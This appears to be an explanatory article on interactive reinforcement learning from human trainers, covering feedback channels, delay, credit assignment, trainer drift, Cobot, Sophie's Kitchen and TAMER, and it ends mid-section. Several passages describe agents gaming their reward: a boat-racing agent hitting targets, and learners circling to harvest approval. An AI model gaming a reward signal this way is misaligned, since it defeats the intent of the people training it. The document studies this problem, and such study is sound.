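# Real-time interactive shaping of reinforcement learning agents by human trainers

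## How a person can steer a learning agent while it acts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or robot, learns from the consequences of its actions. It acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. Usually an engineer writes the rule that produces these numbers before training starts and does not intervene afterwards. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person called the trainer watches the agent act and can approve or disapprove of its actions, correct them, or take the controls. The agent learns from this input.

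Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) point out in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who writes the reward rule in advance has to foresee every obstacle and every trade-off between goals. Trial and error without help can also take millions of attempts, and guidance from a person who knows the task can greatly reduce that number. But unlike a written rule, people respond late, get tired and change their minds, and most of the research on real-time shaping is about coping with these problems.

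In real-time shaping, a trainer sees each behavior only once, but can see how each signal affects the agent and respond to it. In the other common way of using human judgement, people compare recorded clips of the agent, and a training process uses their choices later. People judging recordings can scroll back, as the raters in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) could.

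### A robot and a ball

A small robot stands on a straight track with a ball at one end. Its *state* is the description of its situation that it uses to choose an action, here the number of steps to the ball. Its *actions* are stepping forward, stepping back, and waiting. The *reward* is the number it receives after each action, which is 10 for the step that touches the ball and 0 for everything else. Touching the ball ends the attempt. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy for this task is "always step forward".

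Reward on its own is a poor guide from moment to moment. Two steps from the ball, a step forward and a step back both earn 0, although one is plainly better. Two further quantities express the difference. Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. V(s) is the total it can expect from state s if the policy picks the first action as well. Both shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gives the standard definition, which written out is

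Q(s, a) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where R₀ is the reward for the first action, R₁ the reward for the next, and E the average over anything random in the world or in the policy.

With γ = 0.9 and the always-forward policy, V is 10 at one step from the ball, 9 at two steps and 8.1 at three. At two steps, Q is 9 for stepping forward and 7.29 for stepping back, because stepping back leaves the robot three steps from the ball. These values depend on the policy. If the policy is to wait forever, stepping forward from two steps away has a Q of 0, because the robot then stays one step short of the ball.

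A trainer who approves of a robot's step forward when the reward for that step is 0 is evidently not reporting the reward. The trainer may be judging where the step leads (something like Q) or how it compares with what the robot usually does (Q minus V, the advantage, which is how the COACH algorithm interprets feedback). Algorithms that receive the same button presses can behave quite differently because they make different assumptions about what the presses mean.

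### Four channels

Once the robot can leave the track and steer across an open floor, its action includes a turning angle. If it heads to the right of the ball, the trainer will want to correct it. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) classifies the ways to do this by who holds control. The agent keeps full control when the trainer only evaluates it, and the two share control when the trainer occasionally intervenes.

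At minimum, a trainer can press a button that means "bad". This is evaluative feedback, which *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes as telling the agent how well it is doing but not how to improve. The trainer only has to recognise a bad approach, not be able to drive the robot. But if the robot should have turned left, "bad" rules out only the angle it chose. A sharper right turn is still open, so the robot has to find the left turn by trial. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) note in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* that one wrongly given punishment can take many further signals to undo.

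In corrective feedback, the trainer tells the agent how to change its action, for example "more to the left". *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) defines a relative correction as one that gives a direction but no magnitude. The learner might shift the steering angle by a preset amount, and the trainer repeats the advice until the heading looks right. *CueLearner* (2025) describes such feedback as more informative than a score and less work than supplying the best action. The trainer needs a feel for how a change in steering changes the path, but does not need to be good at the task. Celemin and colleagues describe robots that ended up outperforming the people who had corrected them. The trainer can also easily reverse a mistaken "left" with a "right". Corrective feedback only works when actions lie on a scale, which excludes actions such as waiting.

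In a takeover, the trainer overrides the robot with a joystick, drives it to a ball, for example, and then hands back control. This gives the robot an example of what to do in the situations where it was going wrong. The trainer must be skilled at the controls and watching at the right moment. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the need for constant vigilance limits how long and how widely anyone can train robots this way. They are promoting a system that doesn't need this supervision, but their criticism seems fair.

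Under shared autonomy, the person and the robot steer at the same time. If the robot chooses 10 degrees right, the person pushes 30 degrees left, and the controller weights them equally, the robot turns 10 degrees left. The person has to keep supplying input and learn how it affects the robot's movement, while the robot's own choices change as it learns.

The literature uses the term "shared autonomy" loosely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats interventions as one instance of it, and *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies the term to sessions in which a second person takes over completely and the system suppresses the agent's own actions. Correcting an agent's action is still worth distinguishing from taking over. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* describes DexCap,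 a system for training robot hands that lets the operator either add a correction to the policy's action or take complete control. When the operator adds a correction, the policy's action still helps move the hand, so the result is evidence about the operator and the policy together, whereas during a takeover it is evidence about the operator alone.

### What "fast feedback" can mean

Feedback can be fast in three unrelated senses. *Feedback delay* is the time between a behaviour and the human signal about it. *Feedback rate* is how many signals arrive per minute or per decision. *Response lag* is the time between a signal and a change in what the agent does.

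Delay matters because the agent keeps acting while the trainer reacts. Suppose the robot makes two decisions a second and the trainer needs a second to notice the veer and press "bad". By then the robot has made two more decisions and may already be turning back towards the ball. A learner that attributes the signal to the most recent action will then penalise that correction. Deciding which earlier states and actions a signal refers to is the *credit assignment* problem, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi add that the trainer may have meant a whole sequence of them.

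One remedy they describe is to pause the agent after every step so that the person has time to answer. For the ball robot, a two-second pause after each half-second step makes clear which step the feedback refers to, since the robot has done nothing else in the meantime. But the pause reduces the robot's decisions from 120 to 24 a minute, so the trainer may give fewer signals per minute than before, even when commenting on every decision.

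*GUIDE* (2024) instead has trainers hover a mouse over a window, and the mouse's position gives the learner a value at every time step. This greatly increases the rate of feedback, but people still take just as long to notice when the agent veers, so *GUIDE* assumes that this delay is constant. It also notes that in click-based systems the learner's updates keep pace with the clicks, so more feedback can also shorten the response lag. But more feedback doesn't always shorten the lag. If the robot's engineer replaced the buttons with a slider and, to cope with the extra data, had the learner update once a minute instead of after every press, the robot would receive hundreds of signals a minute but could keep missing the ball for a minute after the first one.

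Methods differ a good deal in how quickly they respond to feedback. In Advice-Operator Policy Improvement, which Celemin and colleagues describe, the teacher marks up a recorded run after it has finished, and the system derives a new policy. In Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans (which shares an acronym with the COACH mentioned earlier but is a different method), the policy changes while the robot is moving, so the teacher sees the effect of a correction and can correct again.

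Late takeovers can also leave out what the agent most needs to learn. If a driver grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the recording shows how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the road. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) tested the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid, using three sets of takeover data of equal size. The agent earned an average reward of 4,165 after training on takeovers with little delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with long delay. The standard deviations run from 194 to 323, so the ordering is fairly clear. The result is limited because a programmed expert did the taking over, and "delay" meant the amount of error that had built up before it stepped in, not elapsed time. In the same framework, the policy retrains only after each run, so even a prompt takeover doesn't change the policy until the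 next attempt.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports from practice that intervening at every minor mistake can slow training and leave the policy reliant on the person. This doesn't contradict the humanoid comparison, which held the amount of data fixed and varied when takeovers began, because the warning is about how often they happen. Ideally, a trainer would step in early on errors that will grow and ignore the rest. People cannot always tell which is which, and some of the human experts in Zhu and colleagues' driving tests waited to see whether the car would recover by itself.

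### What counts as control

These speeds matter mainly because they contribute to *controllability*, which means that a trainer can get the wanted behaviour quickly, reliably and with little effort, can change it later, and can count on it to last. Four measures cover most of this.

The most obvious measure is the time it takes to reach the wanted behaviour, such as the minutes until the robot approaches the ball every time. Another is how easily the trainer can change that behaviour. If the trainer decides that the robot should stop half a metre short, a learner that stores every past signal still has all the old approval for touching the ball, and new signals have to outweigh it. Celemin and colleagues observe that methods which update the policy without keeping the feedback are less sensitive to earlier mistakes. Presumably they are also less affected by old feedback when the trainer changes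 their mind.

Retention is whether the agent keeps the behaviour after the trainer stops. *GUIDE* fits a model to the trainer's feedback so that the model can keep supplying a signal afterwards, and *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) develops this approach further. Such a model will also reproduce the trainer's mistakes. The last measure is human effort, which a count of signals can understate, because a trainer who takes over three times in an hour may have spent the whole hour watching.

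A method that makes the policy easy to change often does worse on retention. If every press shifts the policy, the trainer can easily redirect the agent, but a careless press can just as easily spoil what it has learned.

Most experiments report a task score instead of measuring any of this directly. The score reflects the trainer's control only when the trainer wants what it measures. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite the boat-racing agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in 2016, which collected the highest reward by hitting targets along the track instead of heading for the finish. In the highway driving comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the method with the highest average speed also ended every run early, by crashing or leaving the road. If the ball robot were scored by counting touches, a robot that kicked the ball across the room would score as high as one that rolled up to it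 gently, whichever the trainer wanted.

### Inconsistency and drift

Human signals vary in two ways that call for different treatment. *Inconsistency* means different signals for the same behaviour in the same situation. For example, the trainer presses "bad" when the robot veers ten degrees, but lets it pass the next time. *GAINS* (2026) describes this in takeovers, where people intervene at different times in similar states because of reaction delay or personal judgement, with fatigue adding to the unevenness. *Drift* is a systematic change over the session in the trainer's standards, amount of feedback or readiness to take over. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi collect evidence that people give less feedback over time, and that less of it is positive. Zhu and colleagues expect people to step in later as they come to trust an improving robot.

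Many learning methods assume that the way a teacher gives feedback stays the same throughout training. Celemin and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher's understanding of the task can change during teaching, but they treat the feedback function as fixed for simplicity. This assumption is convenient because it lets the learner pool old and new data.

Pooling feedback works tolerably well when the trainer is inconsistent. If "good" counts as +1 and "bad" as −1, and the trainer disapproves of a ten-degree veer four times out of five, at random, the average settles near −0.6. After a few dozen signals, the learner will almost certainly have the sign right. But averaging reduces only random errors, so it can't correct for a trainer who is always a second late.

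Pooling feedback does not work when the trainer's standards drift. Suppose the trainer approves of the ten-degree veer for the first 50 signals, while the robot is still clumsy, and disapproves of it from then on. The learner's average takes another 50 signals to fall to zero, and until then the learner treats the veer as acceptable, though the trainer objects to it every time. An engineer cannot schedule this drift. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, of the kinds of changing signal it reviews, the human trainer's feedback is the only one whose changes come from outside the learning system.

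Forgetting old feedback reduces the effect of drift in a trainer's standards but makes inconsistency worse, because an average over five recent signals is much noisier than one over a hundred. *Pref-GUIDE* tries to avoid this problem by comparing ratings only with others from the same short period, assuming that a trainer's standards change little within it. At first, a learner can't distinguish drift from inconsistency. If a trainer approves of a veer and disapproves of the same veer a minute later, the trainer may have made a mistake or adopted a new standard, and only further signals can show which.

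## Approval used directly as reward in Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen

The simplest way to learn from a trainer's approval is to treat it as the reward. An engineer replaces the written reward rule in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with a person's signals and leaves the rest unchanged. The algorithm then optimizes for total approval over time. Two early projects did this, Cobot with a chat program and Sophie's Kitchen with a simulated kitchen robot.

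### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-based online world laid out as a mansion, where each room is a chat channel. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a program that logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually among five to twenty people. At first Cobot only responded when someone addressed it, but in May 2000 the researchers let it act unprompted. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions: four ways of raising a topic, two kinds of "roll call" (a local word game in which people sign up to a phrase), a remark about the mood of the room, an introduction between two users, or silence.

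Anyone could reward or punish Cobot with a typed command. Hugs and spanks also counted, at a lower weight, because users were already giving Cobot both. The program credited all feedback to its most recent unprompted action. Because these actions were minutes apart, a trainer's reaction time hardly mattered. But Cobot also answered people who spoke to it, and when someone praised an answer, the program wrongly credited the previous unprompted action.

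Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and chose its actions by mixing the policies of the users present. This limited how much any one enthusiastic user could determine its behaviour for everyone else.

Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one signal for every twenty actions. Most users soon lost interest, with 218 giving 20 signals or fewer. One user, "User M", gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total.

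For most users, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to random choice, but it did better with the few who had clear preferences. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for that user with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 under random choice. User S gave only 69 feedback signals, but these raised the probability of a remark about the room from 0.11 to 0.38. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards each of these users' preferences when they entered the Living Room and shifted back when they left. This is decent evidence that feedback steered the program, though Isbell and colleagues judged the policies against the same feedback that had produced them and did not ask the users separately what they wanted.

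Cobot's average reward per action fell over the five months of the experiment, which would usually count as failure. Isbell and colleagues argue that this measure is wrong for human trainers, because people grow bored with actions they once enjoyed and stop commenting when they are satisfied. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, although Cobot had learned what they liked. Satisfaction is a reasonable explanation, but trainers who lose interest also stop giving feedback. People may also judge each action against the agent's recent performance, and so praise good behaviour less once it is normal.

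Whatever the cause, fading feedback is a problem for an algorithm that maximises reward. Suppose a user rewards the first ten roll calls with +1 each and ignores the next ten. If silence counts as zero, the average reward is 0.5, the same as if the user had approved of only half the roll calls from the start.

### Sophie's Kitchen

Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, has to bake a cake by fetching ingredients, mixing them and putting the mixture in the oven. A person with no special training rewards or punishes it along the way. Unlike Cobot's remarks, Sophie's actions depend on one another, since a cake put in the oven without eggs is spoiled whatever Sophie does next.

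In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied how people used the reward signal. People changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how Sophie learned. They gave more positive than negative feedback, perhaps because they also used it as encouragement. They also gave rewards in advance, to tell Sophie what to do next.

An ordinary learner cannot recognise an anticipatory reward, which refers to an action the agent hasn't taken yet. Suppose Sophie has just put the eggs down in the wrong place, and the trainer gives a reward meaning "now go to the bowl". The algorithm credits the reward to the last action, so Sophie becomes more likely to misplace the eggs. Feedback delay also causes credit assignment errors, but in that case the reward refers to an earlier action. An algorithm that corrects for slow reactions by looking further back would therefore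 make the error with anticipatory rewards worse.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, gave people a separate guidance signal for directing Sophie's next action. A second user study found significant improvements in several measures of learning. Two plausible reasons are that guidance narrows the choice of what to try next and that it gives trainers somewhere else to put messages that would otherwise contaminate the reward. When the researchers later added a button just for encouragement, people put less encouragement into the evaluation signal, which supports the second reason.

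Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) list two further changes, making the robot's learning process more visible to the trainer and making the robot respond to errors by trying to undo them. When a standard learner is punished for putting the eggs down, it lowers its estimate of that action's value and continues from there. The trainer may see no effect until the learner is holding the eggs again, perhaps several attempts later. With undo, Sophie immediately tries to reverse the action. This reduces the response lag to one step, and the next choice starts from the situation before the mistake.

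According to the project page for MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, an agent designed around these human habits learned more quickly and effectively. This is the developers' summary of their own work, but it is consistent with the guidance study. In both cases, the improvement came from changing how the learner used human input, and trainers did not have to give feedback any faster.

### Positive reward cycles

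An agent that maximises total approval can learn the wrong behaviour even if its trainer judges every action promptly and correctly.

Suppose a trainer is teaching a dog to walk along a garden path and into the house. Two steps take the dog to the end of the path, and each earns +1. Entering the house earns +2 and ends the session. From the end of the path, the dog can also cut back across a flowerbed to the start, which earns −1. Although the trainer approves of every right move and disapproves of the wrong one, a lap of the path and flowerbed earns +1, +1 and −1, a net gain of +1. If the dog maximises its total reward and the session has no time limit, it will repeat this *positive reward cycle* forever, because entering the house would stop it from earning more.

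Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows how the trap works. The agent keeps an estimate of each Q(s, a). After an action that leads to state s′ and earns feedback f, it moves the estimate towards

f + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is the discount factor. The second term carries later approval back to earlier actions. The step into the flowerbed earns −1, but it leads to a place where two more rewards are waiting, and its estimate rises accordingly.

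How much it rises depends on γ. From the end of the path, circling forever is worth

(−1 + γ + γ²) / (1 − γ³)

With γ = 0.9 this comes to 2.62, more than the 2 for going indoors, so the dog circles. With γ = 0.5 it comes to −0.29, and the dog goes in. The dog's choice changes at a γ of about 0.88.

A low discount factor therefore breaks the cycle, but it also limits how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the feedback it expects for its next action, so a reward for touching the ball could no longer guide the ball-seeking robot from two steps away. The trainer has to comment on every step that matters. TAMER, a later method, has the same limitation because it picks whichever action it predicts the trainer will rate highest.

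The dog also avoids the house because going in ends the session and cuts off all later reward. If the dog instead returned to the start immediately after going in, and the algorithm counted the next run's rewards too, finishing would earn 4 every three steps and circling only 1. A time limit helps less, because with ten steps the best plan is still to circle twice before going in, for a total of 6 instead of the 4 for going in directly.

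The trainer can also remove the cycle by punishing the dog more heavily for stepping in the flowerbed or by no longer rewarding steps along the path. A trainer who thinks of feedback as an incentive should do one of these after seeing the dog go round again.

### Incentive or message

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested two views of how trainers use reward and punishment. In the first, they are incentives, which the trainer arranges so that the desired behaviour earns the most reward. In the second, they are messages, and "+1" means "that was the right move".

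The task was a three-by-three grid on which a virtual dog had to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 isolated moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. The researchers also asked whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing. Judging by these answers, 36 of the 39 participants had given feedback that made at least one loop worthwhile for a dog. The longest loop, up the path and back through the garden, earned +1.20 on average. These participants used reward and punishment about equally, so such loops can arise without the excess of praise that appeared in Sophie's Kitchen.

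Fifteen participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the message view predicts. Another 16 rewarded any move onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, which neither view had predicted. Both ways of giving feedback create cycles.

Judging isolated moves is an artificial way to train, so the next experiments used a single dog that followed a script and improved over several "days". People lowered their rewards as the dog got better, much as Cobot's users had given less feedback. After two perfect days, the long loop still earned +0.67. After seven perfect days, in a longer version with 41 people, it earned +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. This is the best evidence in the paper for the incentive view. But people were still rewarding each correct step along the path, so shorter loops could still have earned positive reward, and an agent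 that actually maximised reward would have had to get through the early days without starting to circle.

In the last set of experiments, learning algorithms replaced the script that had controlled the dogs or children. In each of three versions, 180 people trained them for ten days of up to ten steps each. Four of the six algorithms maximised reward. The other two treated feedback as evidence about which policy the trainer had in mind. One of these started with all 2,592 possible policies equally likely and, after each signal, gave more weight to the policies consistent with it.

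Participants taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but only those whose learner treated feedback as evidence could reliably teach it to reach the house as well. The reward maximisers often walked up and down the path collecting praise, and participants did not reduce their praise in response. These algorithms could learn the task, since simulated teachers who rewarded only reaching the house and punished wrong turns succeeded with all six.

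The agent waited for feedback after each move, so reaction time and credit assignment cannot explain the failures. Participants had less success with algorithms that planned ahead than with those that learned by trial and error, so when approval is the reward, an agent that is better at getting reward can be harder to steer.

The grid makes cycles unusually easy to create, and each participant gave at most 100 signals. People might learn to use incentives with more practice, but the results are a strong argument against assuming that they will do so unprompted.

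### Short-sighted learners are easier to teach

Ho's earlier thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, points out that a learner that maximises approval as reward can differ from one that treats approval as a message only if the reward maximiser takes future feedback into account. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a simple learner that keeps the average feedback for each action in each state is equivalent to Q-learning with γ = 0 and a learning rate that shrinks as examples accumulate. Changing one or two settings in a reward maximiser can therefore be enough to make it treat approval as a message.

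The researchers recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. Each dog started beside the door and had to learn to head for it from every tile. This is harder than it sounds because the trainer must first lure the dog away from the door so that it visits the other tiles, then teach it to go back. The researchers calculated that an ideal teacher who could see the learner's internal state would need 11 steps on average, whatever the discount factor. People taught some learners better than others. They were fairly efficient when the learner had a low discount factor and a high learning rate, but still fell short of the ideal.

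The high learning rate makes the learner change its estimates a lot after each signal, so the trainer sees the result sooner. Chuang and colleagues also tried showing people, in real time, how each possible signal would change the learner's estimates, but this helped only weakly. People seem to teach better when the learner works the way they expect than when someone shows them how it works.

### A prosthetic arm

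Approval can work as reward in some tasks. *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski and colleagues, 2011) describes a controller for a simulated prosthetic arm that learned successfully from occasional human reward. The controller turned electrical signals from a person's muscles into joint movements. It used an actor-critic method, in which a critic predicts future reward and an actor chooses movements. When more reward arrives than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat what it just did.

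A likely reason for the success is that controlling an arm has no end point. If the user gives approval whenever the arm is moving as intended, the agent collects the most approval by keeping the arm moving that way for as much of the time as possible. Cobot was in a similar position, since a popular roll call didn't end the conversation. In both cases people wanted the approved behaviour to continue, whereas the dog had to give up further approval to complete its task.

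This depends on the user continuing to approve of good movement, and approval may fade as it did with Cobot. If a prosthesis user praised the arm only for correcting an error, the controller could get more reward by making errors and correcting them than by working properly.

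## TAMER and Deep TAMER: learning to predict the trainer's judgement

An agent that adds up approval as reward may circle a garden path to collect more of it. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) instead treats each button press as a judgement of something the agent has just done. The agent learns to predict these judgements and takes the action with the best predicted judgement. Knox and Stone (2008) introduced the method in *TAMER*, using the game of Tetris. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) extended it to agents that act too fast for anyone to comment on a single action.

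### The learning step

Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has an internal rule, H(s, a), that assigns a signal to action a in state s. Nobody can observe this rule, so the agent builds an estimate, Ĥ(s, a), from examples. Each example pairs a state and an action with the signal the trainer gave. Fitting a model to labelled examples is called *supervised learning*.

The program repeats a short loop. It adds up any button presses since the last time step to get a number h. If h is not zero, it calculates how far off the prediction for the agent's last action was,

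error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

and adjusts the model to make the error smaller. The agent then observes its new state, predicts the trainer's signal for every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Knox and Stone used a linear model. It describes a state and an action by a list of numbers called features, multiplies each feature by a learned weight, and adds up the results. The adjustment is

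w ← w + α × error × f

where w is the list of weights, f is the list of features for the last action, and the step size α sets how much one signal changes the model.

Suppose the ball robot is two steps from the ball and has one weight for each action there. It predicts 0.1 for stepping back and 0 for stepping forward or waiting, so it steps back. The trainer presses "bad", which makes h = −1 and the error −1.1. With α = 0.2, the prediction for stepping back falls to −0.12. The next time the robot is two steps away, it will step forward or wait.

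An ordinary reinforcement learner must sometimes try actions that look inferior to find out whether they are actually better. Knox and Stone's agents never did this deliberately, because a trainer who keeps disapproving of an action eventually lowers the agent's prediction of approval for it below that for some alternative. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about a good action. The trainer may then approve of a mediocre action, and the agent will never try the better one.

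The program skips the update when h is zero because a silent trainer may be distracted or may have left satisfied. This deals with the fading feedback that was a problem for Cobot, since a TAMER agent keeps predicting praise after the user falls silent. But if a trainer uses silence to mean "not good enough", the agent learns nothing from it.

### Why the agent looks no further than the next signal

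A reinforcement learner adds up future rewards because the reward for a single action can be uninformative, as with the ball robot. A trainer who approves of a step towards the ball has already considered where it leads. Knox and Stone therefore treat the trainer's signal as a complete judgement of the action. An agent that added predicted future signals to it would count the same benefit twice.

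This removes the positive reward cycle. At the end of the garden path, a dog trained with TAMER goes into the house because it doesn't consider the praise it could get from another lap.

TAMER's code differs only slightly from that of reinforcement learning. Knox and Stone explain how to convert Sarsa, a standard algorithm similar to Q-learning, into TAMER. The programmer sets the discount factor to 0, replaces the task's reward with the trainer's signal, skips the update when there is no signal, and makes the agent always choose the action with the highest prediction. The programmer also removes the mechanism that spreads reward over earlier actions. Knox and Stone suggest a step size of 0.01 or less.

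Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, acknowledge that this short-sightedness forces the trainer to micromanage the agent, and that an agent that seeks long-term approval would demand less of the trainer if it worked. They also looked at five other projects that used human reward, including Cobot and the prosthetic arm, and found that all the agents were short-sighted too, though less so than TAMER.

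Good features reduce the amount of feedback the trainer has to give. If the model describes a Tetris move by the number of holes it leaves in the stack, one press of "bad" lowers the prediction for every move that leaves holes, including moves the trainer has never seen. If the model instead had a separate weight for every board position, the trainer would have to start again each time the board changed.

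### If the trainer's standards change

Ĥ estimates a fixed rule, but Knox and Stone suspected that the trainer's rule changes over time. In 2008 they wrote that trainers' standards rise as the agent improves, citing the research on Cobot and the way animal trainers reward closer and closer approximations of a trick. In 2009 they called this a conjecture and said they had not studied it experimentally. Both times, they recommended using a learner that can update after every signal and follow a changing target.

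The step size controls how quickly it does so. Take one action, described by a single feature with the value 1, for which the prediction has settled at +1. The trainer's standards then change, and every further signal is −1. After n of these signals the prediction is

−1 + 2(1 − α)ⁿ

With α = 0.01, the prediction takes 69 "bad" signals to fall below zero, and with α = 0.1 it takes 7. The number of signals needed doesn't keep growing the longer the trainer has previously approved, as it would with an average over all past feedback. But with the larger step size, one mistaken "bad" lowers the prediction by 0.2 instead of 0.02.

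The agent can change its behaviour sooner than these figures suggest, because the prediction for one action only has to fall below the prediction for another. Knox and Stone point out that, for the same reason, Ĥ need not match the trainer's signals exactly as long as it ranks the actions correctly.

Changes in the trainer's feedback can also harm learning when the trainer is satisfied. If the trainer praises a good action less as it becomes routine, TAMER lowers its prediction for that action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports a robot that unlearned a behaviour in this way.

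### Which decisions a press refers to

In Tetris, Knox and Stone could assign credit with a rule. Their agent chose where each piece would land, placing less than one piece per second, and any press while a piece was falling counted as feedback on the previous piece. By the time the trainer can comment on that piece, the agent has already chosen where the falling one will go, so it may repeat a bad move once before the feedback takes effect.

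The rule breaks down when an agent makes several decisions a second. Knox and Stone's solution for such tasks starts from a probability distribution over feedback delay. If p(x) is the probability density for a delay of x seconds, a decision that was in force from t₁ to t₂ seconds before the press receives the credit

c = ∫ p(x) dx, from x = t₁ to x = t₂

A decision's credit is the probability that the trainer meant that decision, and the credits for all recent decisions add up to 1. Knox and Stone always set the density to zero for delays below 0.2 seconds, because research on human response times indicates that people cannot react faster than that.

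MacGlashan and colleagues give 0.2 to 0.8 seconds as the typical delay, and their robot makes a decision every 33 milliseconds. If the delay is uniformly distributed over that range, one press covers 0.6 seconds of behaviour, or about 18 decisions, and each receives about one eighteenth of the credit. If the decisions were three seconds apart, at most one would fall in the window.

The linear model then uses the credit to average the features of the decisions in the window, compares its prediction for this average with h, and updates the weights as before. If the robot drove straight ahead throughout the window, the average is the features of driving straight, and spreading the credit does no harm. If it turned left for half the window and drove straight for the other half, the press changes the model's predictions for both, each by half as much. A trainer who meant to praise only the left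 turn has also praised driving straight. Later presses will cover other mixtures of behaviour and can gradually separate the two.

This works only if the window contains the behaviour the trainer meant. A trainer who always takes a second and a half to respond will miss that behaviour with every press. Widening the window would include the right decision, but also many more that the trainer didn't mean.

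Knox and Stone told trainers not to give feedback for actions that had not happened yet, to prevent anticipatory rewards like those that people gave Sophie. They added that the agent learns best from prompt, consistent signals.

### Tetris and mountain car

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science. According to the instructions, practice would take about ten minutes and the real session about fifteen. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned without a trainer.

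| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The best of the autonomous learners eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as the trained agents. But the trained agents did better in the early games, and someone with little time, or a robot that wears out, might well prefer 66 lines in three games. This early lead is a little less striking than it looks in the table, because another version of the relational learner reached about 42 lines in its third game. Its developers rejected that version because by the fifth game it had forgotten what it had learned.

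The amount of feedback from trainers rose until the third game and then fell sharply, although the games were about as long as before. Most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game and said they did not think they could make the agent play any better. Knox and Stone suspect that the agent stopped improving because the learner's fixed step size and linear model could not capture a person's judgements well enough. If so, the trainers, who had quickly taught the agent to play decently, could not have improved its play further.

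With so few people, a single result can also shift the average a lot. One agent cleared 809 lines in its ninth game, which alone raised the average for that game by about 90 lines.

In the mountain-car task, a simulated car sits between two hills and has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach the top of one of them. The car chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone spread the credit for each of the trainer's button presses evenly over delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, a range that spans between two and three decisions. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 attempts at the hill, with the first agent as practice.

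Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa, one tuned to do well over the first 3 attempts and the other over the first 20. On average, the trained agents consistently beat the first version. They beat the second for 5 attempts, after which it performed about as well. Over the whole run, the trained agents took less total time than either. If anything, the comparison favours Sarsa, because its learning time excludes the many trial runs used to tune it.

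The choice of trainer mattered. Agents with the best five trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those with the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. Choosing the best and worst trainers after the fact exaggerates the gap, since luck partly determines who is in each group. Technical knowledge does not seem to explain the gap, because the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

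Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many autonomous learners overtake TAMER agents as training goes on. They describe human feedback as rich in information but flawed, because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. The task's own reward, they say, is flawless but carries little information. To combine the two, they trained a TAMER agent first and then used its Ĥ to guide a Sarsa learner. They tried eight ways of doing this on the mountain car task, and several did better than TAMER or Sarsa alone.

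### Does it matter that the trainer is teaching?

In the mountain-car instructions, Knox and Stone told trainers that more frequent feedback generally improves learning, up to a point. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues tested two ways of changing how often people give feedback. In both experiments, students at the University of Texas at Austin trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. To measure what an agent had learned, the researchers froze its model after every 80 piece placements and had it play 20 games without feedback.

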